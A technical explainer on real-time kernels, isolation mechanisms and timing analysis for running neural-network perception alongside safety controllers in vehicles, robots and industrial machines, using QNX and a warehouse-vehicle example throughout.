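# Real-time operating systems and trusted execution for safety-critical AI in vehicles, robots and industrial control

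## Why AI and safety functions are separated on one chip

A real-time operating system (RTOS) is designed so that engineers can calculate in advance an upper limit on how long a task will take to respond. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. Makers of cars, robots and factory machines use both, along with several related techniques, when they run neural networks on the same chip as the software that brakes, steers or stops the machine. The network recognises people, lanes or workpieces, and the safety software has to keep working when the network or the large operating system underneath it fails.

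### Deadlines and the cost of delay

A control loop reads sensors, computes a command, sends it to a motor or a brake, and repeats. Each pass has a deadline. Engineers call the deadline hard if missing it even once counts as a failure, however good the late answer is. With a soft deadline, a late answer is only less useful. A video player, for example, can drop a frame and carry on.

Braking has hard deadlines because the machine keeps moving while its computer works. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, a paper on driving networks that trade accuracy against speed, write the stopping distance as

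d = v²/(2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce, and L the delay between sensing and acting. The second term is the distance covered before the brakes engage at all.

For example, a warehouse vehicle travelling at 2 m/s might run two programs. A neural network under Linux detects people, processing a camera image every 50 ms. A stop controller under an RTOS runs every 10 ms, reads the latest detection and the wheel speed, and commands the brakes. If the brakes can slow the vehicle at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop. A 100 ms delay before braking adds 2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.2 m, for a total of 1.2 m.

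Some delay is part of the design. If a person steps out just after the camera takes a picture, the next picture may come 50 ms later, and the result may wait another 10 ms for the controller's next pass. At 2 m/s, those 60 ms add 12 cm of travel, not counting the time the network needs. Designers can include a delay in the safety distance only if they know its upper limit.

Weng and Yun used the driving simulator CARLA to measure the effect of delaying commands from neural networks that steered from camera images. With delays of up to 100 ms, the simulated cars finished at least 91% of their runs and collided in no more than a quarter of them. At 200 ms, they finished at most 8% and collided in 83% to 100%. Performance began to drop at around 150 ms. Each configuration had only twelve runs, and the controller also issued commands less often in the slower settings, so the exact threshold applies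 only to this set-up. But the networks were the same at every delay, so lateness alone was enough to make the cars crash.

### Why neural-network software is hard to trust with a deadline

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that usually surrounds a neural network in a robot or vehicle: a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, many third-party libraries and a general-purpose operating system, typically Linux. The framework's developers did not follow safety-critical programming practices, and they tuned it for average speed. Chip designers did the same with the accelerators it depends on, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, most often graphics processors (GPUs).

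A model's average running time does not show whether it will meet every deadline. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) gives timings for one model under TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software. On an otherwise quiet machine, the model took 1.23 ms on average but 3.9 ms in the slowest of 500 runs, so a designer who budgeted for the average would have allowed less than a third of the time needed. Under light memory stress, the average rose only to 1.47 ms, while the slowest run took 6.8 ms. Memory stress may not account for the whole increase in the slowest time, because the stressed test had four times as many runs and so more chances to include a rare slow one.

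Ordinary testing can miss the problem. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an experiment in which inference on the main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 ms when other software loaded that processor to 75%. The distribution of predictions stayed the same, so an accuracy test would not have detected the slowdown. A version running on the GPU stayed at about 10.6 ms under the same load. In the warehouse vehicle, a detector that took 73.7 ms per image would overrun its 50 ms period, so it would have to skip images or fall further behind with each one.

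Timing can vary widely even with a small network. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum with a 769-parameter network running under Linux. Over 10,000 samples, the complete exchange between the real-time side and the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The control period was 4 ms, so the slowest exchange finished only 24 microseconds before the period ended. In vehicle perception, the scene adds further variation. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) explains that cropping each image to its important region reduces computation but makes the running time depend on the region's size.

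The outputs of an AI component are hard to check, which makes its timing problems harder to tolerate. A braking rule can be specified in one sentence, such as "cut motor power when the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance plus a margin", and a tester can check the program against it. Nobody can write a comparable definition of a person in terms of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a 2018 assessment of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, reviewed the standard's methods for detecting software errors. Range checks on inputs and outputs work as well for a learned component as for any other, but plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitoring work only to the extent that somebody has written at least a partial specification.

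### From two computers to one

For a long time, robot makers used dedicated microcontrollers for motor control and separate Linux machines for perception, according to *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Every added sensor and accelerator increased the cost, the wiring and the number of parts that could fail. Weight and power consumption were further reasons to combine these functions on one chip, especially in machines that run on batteries. Demand for computing power put similar pressure on carmakers. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview*, from the consortium that standardises much of the industry's basic software, names image and radar processing, sensor fusion and machine learning as reasons to support high-performance processors and accelerators.

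Using two computers remains a valid design. The same AUTOSAR document includes a design in which a separate safety computer checks a driving computer that has no safety rating of its own. In *When Intelligence Needs Determinism*, a marketing paper for the RTOS maker QNX and the chipmaker Intel, Leung calls consolidation onto a shared platform "a necessity", and adds that without strong isolation it "simply concentrates risk". The claim that consolidation is necessary comes from companies that sell the consolidated platform, but the claim about risk has some independent support.

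Yen and colleagues measured the timing of an industrial arm whose controller ran 1,000 times a second on a four-core chip. When perception software competed for the chip, the cycle time deviated from its usual value by up to 321.5 microseconds, and by more than 50 microseconds in about 2% of cycles. When the researchers gave the controller its own partition and replayed the same workload, the largest deviation fell to 32.8 microseconds. Neither configuration missed a cycle, so sharing the chip reduced the safety margin but did not break control. The team tested only one kind of workload.

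### Ratings and freedom from interference

Engineers use the term mixed criticality for software with different safety requirements running on the same hardware. Two families of standards define levels for these requirements. Industry uses IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* separates what a safety function does from how likely it is to do it satisfactorily. Stopping before reaching a person is a function, and the SIL covers only the likelihood that it works satisfactorily. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level lowers that limit tenfold.

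ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most stringent. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines each level by the requirements and safety measures a developer must apply. Software that needs only ordinary quality management is labeled QM, which is not an ASIL. Vendors sell kernels certified for the higher levels, but no one sells a whole Linux system running a neural network with comparable certification.

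That gap matters because, as AUTOSAR summarises ISO 26262, a developer who combines software of different ratings must either develop all of it to the highest rating present or ensure freedom from interference for the higher-rated parts. For the warehouse vehicle, the first option would mean developing Linux, the accelerator's driver and the neural-network framework as strictly as the stop controller. Makers choose the second option because that software runs to millions of lines of code, most of it written by outsiders for other purposes.

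TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) restates the definition in ISO 26262: one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the other can cause it to fail. AUTOSAR sorts the possible causes into memory, timing, execution and exchange of information. In the warehouse vehicle they look like this:

- **Memory:** a stray write by the detector changes the speed value that the stop controller is about to read.
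- **Timing:** the detector keeps a processor core busy, and the stop controller misses its 10 ms slot.
- **Execution:** the stop controller waits for a lock that the crashed detector will never release.
- **Exchange of information:** a detection arrives corrupted, twice, or half a second old.

Spatial isolation protects a component's memory and devices from other components, and temporal isolation protects its processor time. A real-time kernel such as QNX can provide much of both, as can a hypervisor, which divides one computer into virtual machines. The two sides still have to communicate, and Yen and colleagues point out that partitioning a chip does not check the data that crosses the boundary. They add checksums, sequence numbers and timestamps to check it.

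Freedom from interference concerns what ISO calls cascading failures, in which the failure of one element causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event disables both elements at once. If two computers have separate power supplies, one can keep running when the other loses power. But programs on one chip may share a power supply, a clock and a piece of silicon, and software isolation cannot keep the stop controller running if the chip loses power.

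### Random faults, design faults and attacks

A protection that works against one cause of failure may be useless against another. Random hardware faults occur when a part wears out or radiation flips a bit in memory. Engineers cannot predict when a fault will occur but can estimate how often, and a second copy of the hardware helps because the same fault is unlikely to affect both copies at once.

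A design fault, which the standards call systematic, is a mistake in the specification, the program or the circuit. It produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and a second copy of the program will contain it too. The standards therefore emphasize how developers specify, review and test software.

A bug that surfaces once in a billion random inputs may be tolerable in a machine that nobody wants to harm, but an attacker can search for that input and needs to find it only once. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran et al., 2026) cites the remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which gave the attackers control of critical functions. Safety standards leave most protection against attacks to others. For example, according to the scope of its third edition, IEC 61508 sets no requirements of its own against malicious action beyond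 the initial analysis of hazards and risks. TEEs come from security work and are meant to protect code and data even from a compromised operating system.

### What isolation cannot do

Isolation can stop a failing AI component from damaging other software, but it cannot make the component's output correct. Suppose the detector fails to recognise a person in a dark coat and reports an empty aisle with high confidence. The message reaches the stop controller on time, with a valid checksum and a fresh timestamp. The vehicle drives on, even though memory protection, scheduling and message checks have all worked as designed.

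This failure fits badly into the categories above because the hardware is intact, no attacker is present, and the code contains no mistake for a programmer to find. ISO 26262 was not written for such cases. In the scope of Part 9, ISO (2018) states that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has malfunctioned. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) concludes that the standard therefore cannot account for an automated driving component that is simply unable to comprehend its surroundings.

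A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, published by the British standards body BSI, includes explicit rules for AI. It sorts AI software into classes and accepts the second class only with extra requirements from a companion specification. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

Plausibility checks catch some wrong outputs. A simple speed limit, for example, will reject a network's command to drive the warehouse vehicle at 20 m/s. But a false "no person ahead" is plausible, so catching it requires other evidence about the aisle. Nesti and colleagues built a small rover on this principle, with a 100 ms control loop and a top speed of about 3 m/s. They treated the neural network as untrustworthy. The safety software ran in its own isolated half of the chip and measured distances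 with a laser scanner, without using the camera. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safety software triggered a stop within one control cycle, whatever speed the network had commanded.

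## How a real-time kernel isolates memory and processor time

The stop controller in the warehouse vehicle needs spatial and temporal isolation from the programs that share its chip. QNX OS 8.0, an RTOS from BlackBerry's QNX division, offers both, and its manuals describe the mechanisms in enough detail to follow step by step. The manuals are the vendor's own description of the design, so they aren't evidence of how well it performs.

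### What stays in the kernel

A processor runs code either in privileged mode, where the code can access all memory and devices, or in user mode, where it can access only what the kernel allows. In Linux, drivers, file systems and networking run in privileged mode and share one address space with the core of the kernel. A memory error in the network software can therefore corrupt the kernel or any other service in it, as BlackBerry's *The Microkernel Meets High-Performance Computing* (2024) points out.

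A microkernel keeps only scheduling, memory protection, message passing and a few related functions in privileged mode. QNX's *A true kernel* lists the kernel's functions as threads, scheduling, timers, signals, thread synchronisation and message routing. The processor enters the microkernel only when a program makes a kernel call, an error occurs or a device raises an interrupt.

QNX pairs the microkernel with a process manager, which creates processes, manages memory and maintains the path names that programs use to find services. According to QNX's *Process Manager*, the two form a single module, procnto, and share an address space. Both therefore belong to the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Drivers run outside procnto in their own memory, with the same status as any other application.

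### A message to a driver and back

Suppose the stop controller in the warehouse vehicle has to send a brake command to the motor driver, the program that operates the motor electronics. QNX's *Synchronous message passing* describes the exchange, which here takes four steps:

1. The motor driver calls `MsgReceive()`. No message is waiting, so the kernel blocks the driver and lets another thread run.
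2. The stop controller calls `MsgSend()` with the brake command. The kernel passes the command to the driver, blocks the controller and makes the driver ready to run.
3. The driver writes the command to the motor electronics.
4. The driver calls `MsgReply()`. The kernel passes the result back and makes the controller ready to run again.

If the driver is still busy at step 2, the controller waits until the driver next calls `MsgReceive()`. The kernel copies the data in both directions, as QNX's *Interprocess Communication (IPC)* explains, so the driver never needs access to the controller's memory.

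If the driver crashes while the controller is waiting, the kernel unblocks the controller and `MsgSend()` returns an error. The controller can then try another way of stopping the vehicle. But if the driver hangs without crashing, the controller gets no error and stays blocked. Designers have to cover that case with a time limit on the call or a watchdog that terminates the stuck driver.

Messages also give an attacker who already controls one program a way to reach the drivers. QNX acknowledges in *Message passing* that this creates "potential local exploits" that a system with its drivers inside the kernel would not have. It considers the weakness minor because embedded systems "generally aren't overly concerned with local attacks". That reasoning is less reassuring for a machine that also runs a neural-network framework, because an attacker could get in through any of the framework's many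 third-party libraries. To address the weakness, QNX provides a security policy that lists which processes may communicate. In the warehouse vehicle, such a policy would let the stop controller, but not the detector, send messages to the motor driver.

### How the hardware blocks a stray write

Every program on QNX uses virtual addresses. The processor's memory-management unit (MMU) translates each address into a physical one, using tables that the operating system maintains for each process. The tables divide memory into pages, usually 4 KB in size, and record whether the process may read or write each one.

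Suppose a bug makes the detector write to a wrong address. If the detector's page tables have no entry for that address, or the entry forbids writing, the MMU stops the write and the processor enters the kernel, which can send the detector a signal that normally ends it. The detector can't overwrite the stop controller's speed value because no address in the detector's page tables maps to it. Both processes may use the same numerical address, but it maps to different physical memory in each.

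The MMU does not check whether the data in a permitted write is valid, so a buffer overflow that stays within the detector's own pages can corrupt its results without causing a fault. QNX catches one common kind of overflow by placing an unmapped guard page at the end of each thread's stack. Shared memory is also vulnerable, because a process with write permission can put invalid data there. A designer can limit the damage by giving the receiving process read-only access to data it does not need to change.

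QNX 8.0 also removed a source of delay. Many operating systems assign physical memory only when a program first uses it, which can interrupt a control loop. According to QNX's *Memory management*, version 8.0 allocates all the physical memory when a program creates a region and refuses the request if there is too little, so any later memory fault means an error.

### Devices that bypass the processor

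A graphics processor (GPU) or network card can read and write memory without going through the main processor, a method called direct memory access (DMA). If the detector's GPU driver passes the GPU a wrong output address, the GPU may write its results over the stop controller's data. The MMU cannot prevent this because it checks only the main processor's accesses. A system memory management unit (SMMU) does the same job for devices, translating each address a device uses and blocking accesses outside the regions that software has assigned to that device.

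QNX programs this hardware through a service called smmuman. A designer can set the permitted regions in a configuration file at startup, or drivers can register them while the system runs. According to QNX's *Mapping DMA devices and memory regions through the API*, a program can also have the service report illegal accesses.

The protection an SMMU provides depends on the board. QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* warns that on some Arm boards the hardware does not report to the service which PCI device made an access, and that some boards have too few identifiers to give each device its own. If the GPU and the network card share an identifier, the SMMU cannot restrict them to different memory regions. A maker who relies on an SMMU for freedom from interference therefore has to check the chip and board as well as the operating system.

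### Restarting a crashed driver

Because a driver is an ordinary process, developers can usually stop and restart it without rebooting. QNX's High Availability Manager can do this automatically. It monitors chosen processes, and when one fails or stops responding, it carries out the recovery steps the designer defined, such as starting a new copy and notifying the programs that used the old one.

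The manager could fail, so a twin process called the Guardian stands by. Both keep their records in shared memory, so if the manager fails, the Guardian can create a new Guardian and take over with the same records. According to QNX's *Using the High Availability Manager*, the system can recover completely if either process fails. The shared records are still a possible common cause of failure, because a bug that corrupts them would affect both processes.

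In a product brief, QNX claims that a failed component can restart "immediately with minimal impact on the rest of the system". The impact depends on what the component does. If the vehicle were moving at 2 m/s and its camera driver needed half a second to restart, it would travel 1 m without a new image. The stop controller keeps running during the restart, so it can detect the missing images and brake.

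### How other kernels divide the work

Linux also gives every application its own address space, so a stray write in a detector cannot reach a stop controller that runs as a separate process. The difference is that Linux runs an accelerator's driver inside the kernel, where a bad write can damage the whole kernel. Such a driver is often large and comes from the chipmaker. PREEMPT_RT, the real-time option for Linux, improves timing by letting urgent threads interrupt most kernel code and by running most interrupt handlers as threads with priorities, but it leaves the drivers in the kernel.

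VxWorks, a commercial RTOS from Wind River, can run applications as separate protected processes but keeps its usual drivers in the kernel. It shows that a system can have predictable timing without a microkernel, since guaranteeing a maximum response time doesn't require isolating drivers.

The seL4 microkernel leaves more to programs outside the kernel than QNX does, including process management. Its developers therefore have much less privileged code to verify, and they have produced a mathematical proof about it. However, someone then has to build the rest of the operating system. *Bridging Academia and Industry* (Shen, Elkaduwe and Swamy, 2024) describes a vehicle system called SkyOS-M that adds separate servers for processes, time, devices, networking and files.

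Huawei's HongMeng is a microkernel meant to be practical for phones and cars as well as small embedded devices. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao et al., 2024) describes it as a commercial kernel that is compatible with Linux applications and can reuse Linux drivers. This spares a carmaker much of the porting work that QNX or seL4 requires. But the reused drivers still contain their bugs, so the safety benefit depends on how strongly HongMeng isolates each driver from the rest of the system.

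### The cost of a message

A monolithic kernel such as Linux handles a request to a driver with a direct call inside the kernel, while a microkernel has to switch to the driver's process and back. According to BlackBerry, this adds two switches between user and privileged mode and two between processes. BlackBerry argues that the overhead matters only when the requested operation is very small, but doesn't give a figure in processor cycles.

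The seL4 project reports that on an Arm Cortex-A57 core running at 1.9 GHz, a call to another process takes 420 cycles on average and the reply 438, or about 0.45 microseconds in total. The developers measured their own kernel, but they publish the benchmark code, so others can repeat the test. Gerwin (2021) explained on the project's mailing list that the test messages carried no data. Longer messages don't fit in the processor's registers and take more time.

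They include no comparable measurement of QNX. Gernot Heiser (2024), a leading figure in the seL4 project, wrote that everything he had seen of QNX suggested many thousands of cycles per message, "probably >10,000". This is a competitor's estimate, but it can serve as a pessimistic assumption. At 1.9 GHz, 10,000 cycles take about 5.3 microseconds. A stop controller that sends ten messages in each 10 ms pass would spend about 53 microseconds on them, or half a percent of its period. A network service that handled 100,000 messages a second would use half a processor core. Message overhead therefore calls for care in routing video and network traffic, but it is a poor reason to reject a microkernel for braking.

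In a benchmark published in August 2026, QNX ran an image classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a separate AI accelerator, under its own operating system and under PREEMPT_RT Linux. The accelerator's driver ran as an ordinary process under QNX and as part of the kernel under Linux. Across a million images on each system, QNX averaged 1.468 ms per image and Linux 1.528 ms. Times also varied less under QNX, with a standard deviation of 9.2 microseconds, compared with 24.1 under Linux.

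The test does not isolate the effect of the kernel design, because part of the difference may come from the two drivers. Linux made about 21,400 more driver calls than QNX in each run of 10,000 images, and almost all of the extra calls were buffer-synchronisation calls that the QNX driver did not make. The paper also reports averages and spreads but not the time for the slowest image, which a designer with a hard deadline needs.

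### From interrupt to driver

A device raises an interrupt when it has new data. In QNX 8.0, according to QNX, the interrupt controller passes the signal to a processor core, which enters the kernel. The kernel identifies the interrupt, masks it so it cannot fire again yet, and makes the driver's interrupt service thread ready to run. That thread services the device, unmasks the interrupt and waits for the next one.

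Earlier versions also let drivers install interrupt routines that ran inside the kernel. QNX removed these routines in 8.0, according to its *Kernel and process manager*. The handler now runs as an ordinary thread, so a bad pointer in it cannot overwrite the kernel. According to QNX, a slow handler delays only its own device. This is true only if the designer chooses the priorities well, because a slow high-priority thread also delays every lower-priority thread on the same core.

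Interrupt latency is the time from a device's signal to the first instruction of the driver's thread. QNX's *Interrupt latency* gives the worst case as the normal latency plus the longest time that software keeps interrupts disabled. On some x86 computers, the firmware can also suspend the whole operating system to run its own code. QNX warns that its system cannot prevent or detect these pauses, and advises against using such computers.

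On its product page, QNX lists a latency of about 10 to 20 microseconds for version 8.0 and less than about 50 microseconds for version 7.1. It does not specify the processor or the load, so engineers cannot use these figures as limits for a particular vehicle.

Three studies of PREEMPT_RT describe their test conditions more clearly. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) tested whether a heavily loaded Raspberry Pi 5 could meet the 4 ms deadline of a drone's control loop. *Towards a RISC-V Open Platform for Next-generation Automotive ECUs* (2023) ran a five-minute stress test on an older kernel. *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 us Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation* (2025) used an oscilloscope for 24 hours to measure the delay between an electrical input and the software's output.

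| System | Latency in microseconds | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, real-time priority 99 | 1,848 (slowest) | *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* |
| The same with PREEMPT_RT | 224 (slowest) | *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* |
| Linux 4.19 | 13,400 (slowest) | *Towards a RISC-V Open Platform for Next-generation Automotive ECUs* |
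| The same with PREEMPT_RT | 159 (slowest) | *Towards a RISC-V Open Platform for Next-generation Automotive ECUs* |
| PREEMPT_RT Linux, 24 hours | 4.1 to 72 (fastest and slowest) | *Towards Deterministic Sub-0.5 us Response on Linux through Interrupt Isolation* |
| QNX OS 8.0 | about 10 to 20 | QNX, the vendor |
| seL4 on a Cortex-A57 | 0.4 (average) | seL4, its developers |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the hardware, the load and the exact quantity measured differ. The seL4 figure is an average and covers only the time the kernel needs to start a handler. The comparisons within a single study are more informative, and in both of them PREEMPT_RT cut the slowest response time by a factor of eight or more. In the drone test, ordinary Linux with a real-time priority met the 4 ms deadline, but with the default scheduler the delay exceeded 9.4 ms.

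*Open Source Real Time Operating Systems Overview* compared VxWorks with RTEMS, an open-source RTOS, and a real-time Linux on PowerPC hardware in 2001. It found RTEMS comparable to VxWorks and the real-time Linux slower than both. These results are too old to guide a choice today.

The Linux maxima are only the slowest responses observed. *Running benchmarks*, from Xenomai, a project that builds real-time extensions for Linux, describes a "non-formal, probabilistic" method in which developers run the system under heavy load for many hours and treat the slowest response as the limit. A delay of 72 microseconds would hardly matter to a 10 ms stop controller, but it is unknown whether some rare combination of events could cause a much longer one.

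### Fixed priorities and priority inversion

Low interrupt latency helps only if the right thread runs next. Most real-time kernels use fixed-priority scheduling. The designer gives each thread a priority number, and the kernel always runs the ready thread with the highest number. When a higher-priority thread becomes ready, it immediately interrupts the running one. QNX applies other scheduling rules, such as taking turns, only among threads of equal priority.

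Designers often assign higher priorities to tasks with shorter periods, a rule called rate-monotonic assignment. In the warehouse vehicle, the stop controller, which runs every 10 ms, would rank above the detector, which runs every 50 ms. Because the rule depends only on timing, the designer may have to rank a safety task with a long period higher than the rule would place it, then check that the other tasks still meet their deadlines.

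When threads share a server, work for a lower-priority thread can delay a higher-priority one, a problem known as priority inversion. Suppose a logging thread with priority 10 asks a sensor server with priority 22 for a long calculation. The server does the work at priority 22, so a control thread with priority 13 cannot run until the calculation finishes.

QNX prevents priority inversion by having the server inherit its client's priority. In the example, which uses the numbers in QNX's *Priority inheritance and messages*, the server drops to priority 10 while it serves the logger, so the control thread can interrupt it. If the control thread then sends a request, the kernel raises the server to the control thread's priority of 13 before the server receives the message. Without this increase, a thread with priority 11 could keep the server from finishing, and the control thread would have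 to wait for that less important thread.

Priority inversion can still occur when every thread of a server is busy, because the kernel cannot tell which thread will be free first and raises the priority of one of them. QNX's *Server boost* calls this "a known limitation", attributes it to poor server design, and advises keeping at least one server thread free to receive requests. A designer therefore has to know how many requests can arrive at once.

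Locks can also delay high-priority threads. A low-priority thread may hold a lock that a high-priority thread needs, while a medium-priority thread keeps the holder from running. With priority inheritance, the holder temporarily takes on the priority of the waiting thread. Timesys' *What is Priority Inversion?* compares this with a priority ceiling, which raises any thread that takes the lock to the highest priority of all the threads that might use it. A ceiling takes effect before a conflict occurs, but the developer has to work out the right value for each lock.

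### Processor budgets in QNX 8.0

Priorities protect the stop controller from less urgent threads but not from more urgent ones. If a high-priority device driver enters an endless loop, every lower-priority thread on that core stops running. A processor budget limits the damage by capping how long a thread may run at its full priority.

Earlier versions of QNX offered partitions that reserved a share of processor time for a group of threads, as BlackBerry's *Where Does the Time Go?* (2021) explains. In a QNX forum thread, *Adaptive Partitioning Scheduler availability in QNX 8.0 ?*, a reply signed Elad states that the adaptive version of this feature "is not available in 8.0". The main reason given is that the feature did not fit the new scheduler, which guarantees constant-time scheduling decisions. The reply recommends sporadic scheduling instead.

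QNX's *Sporadic scheduling* describes a mechanism that gives a thread a normal priority, a low priority, a budget C and a period T. The thread runs at its normal priority until it has used up C, then drops to the low priority until the kernel refills the budget. With a budget of 2 ms and a period of 10 ms, a runaway driver would get about a fifth of the processor's time at its normal priority. Beyond that, it would run only when no thread above its low priority needed the processor.

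QNX simplified the standard version of this algorithm by allowing only one pending refill per thread and having each refill restore the whole budget. As described, this rule lets a thread run for nearly twice its budget without a break, which designers have to allow for when they calculate deadlines. For example, a thread with a 2 ms budget might run for 0.1 ms at time 0 and then wait, which schedules a refill at 10 ms. If it wakes at 8.1 ms, it can use its remaining 1.9 ms just before the refill and another 2 ms just after it, so lower-priority threads wait 3.9 ms in a row.

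The budget also applies to a single thread, whereas a partition covered a whole group. Neural-network frameworks start many threads, and ten of them with budgets of 10% each could use all of a core's time. The designer can protect the stop controller by giving all of these threads lower priorities than it has, or by confining them to other cores.

QNX writes in a product brief for the safety-certified edition that temporal isolation gives components "specific time slots for execution". A priority-based scheduler does not provide such slots by itself. QNX's *Scheduling policies* refers developers to MotionWise Schedule for automated schedules. This add-on from TTTech Auto can start tasks at planned times. QNX's product page lists it as ASIL B, two levels below the certified kernel's ASIL D.

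### The response-time equation

Fixed priorities make it possible to calculate whether every task will meet its deadline. For a task i, the longest response time R_i satisfies

R_i = C_i + Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ × C_j

where the sum runs over all tasks j with higher priority. C is a task's longest execution time, T is the shortest interval between two of its starts, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The fraction counts how many times task j can start while task i is unfinished, and each start costs C_j.

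R_i appears on both sides of the equation, so engineers solve it by iteration. They start with R_i = C_i, substitute it into the right side to get a new R_i, and repeat until the value stops changing. If R_i exceeds the task's deadline before then, the task can miss it.

Take three tasks on one core, in order of priority, with deadlines equal to their periods:

| Task | C (ms) | T (ms) | Longest response (ms) |
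|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |

Nothing interrupts task 1, so it finishes within 1 ms. Task 2 may have to wait for task 1 once and finishes within 3 ms. For task 3, the estimates are:

- 4 + ⌈4/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈4/10⌉ × 2 = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7
- 4 + ⌈7/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈7/10⌉ × 2 = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8
- 4 + ⌈8/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈8/10⌉ × 2 = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8

The estimate settles at 8 ms, well within the 20 ms deadline. A timeline shows the same result. If all three tasks become ready at 0 ms, task 1 runs until 1 ms and task 2 until 3 ms. Task 3 then runs until 5 ms, when task 1 interrupts it for 1 ms. Task 3 resumes at 6 ms and finishes its last 2 ms of work at 8 ms.

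The basic equation leaves out time spent waiting for lower-priority tasks, so engineers add it as a separate term. If task 3 can hold a lock for up to 1 ms while task 1 needs it, task 1 may take up to 2 ms to finish instead of 1 ms, provided the kernel uses priority inheritance. Without priority inheritance, task 2 could interrupt task 3 while task 3 holds the lock, and task 1 would need 4 ms, most of its 5 ms period.

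### What the equation assumes

The calculation is reliable only if the execution times in it are accurate. The three tasks in the example use only 60% of the processor, but if each took 50% longer than expected, task 3 would need 18 ms instead of 8, because the more urgent tasks would interrupt it more often. If each took twice as long, task 3 would miss its deadline. Such errors are plausible on a multicore chip, where programs on other cores can slow a task by competing for memory.

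Timing calculations must also include the kernel's own longest delay. *WCET*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports a complete analysis of that kernel's longest execution times on the ARM11, an older Arm processor. The analysis gave a safe upper limit about four times the longest time the researchers could produce in tests. The gap may come partly from excess caution in the analysis and partly from real delays that the tests did not trigger. The limit also depends on the researchers' reasoning by hand about how many times some loops could repeat.

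Finally, the equation assumes that the kernel always runs the most urgent ready task and keeps other programs out of that task's memory. A scheduler defect or an attacker who controls the kernel can break either condition, and task 3 may then take longer than 8 ms or never finish.

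## Delays from shared caches, memory and AI accelerators

On a chip with several cores, the execution times in the response-time equation depend on what the other cores and the GPU are doing. In the warehouse vehicle, the detector can slow the stop controller even if the detector runs on its own core and in its own memory, because both programs fetch their data through the same hardware.

### Where a memory request waits

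When the stop controller reads a value, its core first checks its private caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. If the value is missing, the request goes to a larger cache that several cores share. If it is missing there too, the request crosses the interconnect, the network that links the parts of the chip, to the memory controller, which fetches the data from main memory (DRAM).

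The detector can delay the controller's memory requests at every stage after the private caches. Its images and model weights push the controller's data out of the shared cache, so the controller has to fetch it from DRAM again. The shared cache can also track only a limited number of unfinished fetches, and when the detector's fetches take up all the slots, other requests have to wait. The detector's traffic also fills the interconnect and the memory controller's queue. Memory controllers commonly reorder that queue to move as much data as possible, so an urgent request gets no preference.

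A program whose data fits in the private caches avoids most of these delays. Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, ran image-processing programs on one core while a second core generated memory traffic. On a Rockchip RK3588 chip, the traffic barely slowed a localisation program that seldom used the shared cache but clearly slowed a program that matches stereo images. A small stop controller may therefore be delayed less than software that processes laser scans, as long as other tasks on its core don't push its data out of the private caches.

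### Measured slowdowns

The effect varies greatly between chips. On the Rockchip RK3568, which has a 512 KB shared cache, Pradhan and colleagues' object tracker took up to 1.59 times as long when another core wrote continuously to memory. On the RK3588, whose shared cache is six times as large, none of their interference patterns slowed the tracker by more than 10%.

GPUs add much more memory traffic than a single processor core. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer whose processor and GPU share one memory, as they do on NVIDIA's Jetson boards for robots. While a language model ran on the GPU, obstacle mapping, stereo matching and other tasks on the processor took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The same test on a server whose GPU has its own memory showed no slowdown, so the shared memory was the likely cause. Limiting the language model to 8 of the GPU's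 compute units instead of 48 hardly helped, because even a few units can send enough memory requests to delay the processor's.

An attacker can do far more damage by exploiting the structure of DRAM. A memory chip has banks that work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Successive requests for different rows in the same bank must start about 60 nanoseconds apart. Since each request fetches 64 bytes, a bank can deliver as little as 64 bytes / 60 ns, or about 1.07 GB/s. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured 1.04 GB/s in this worst case on a Jetson AGX Orin, a board whose peak memory bandwidth is 204.8 GB/s.

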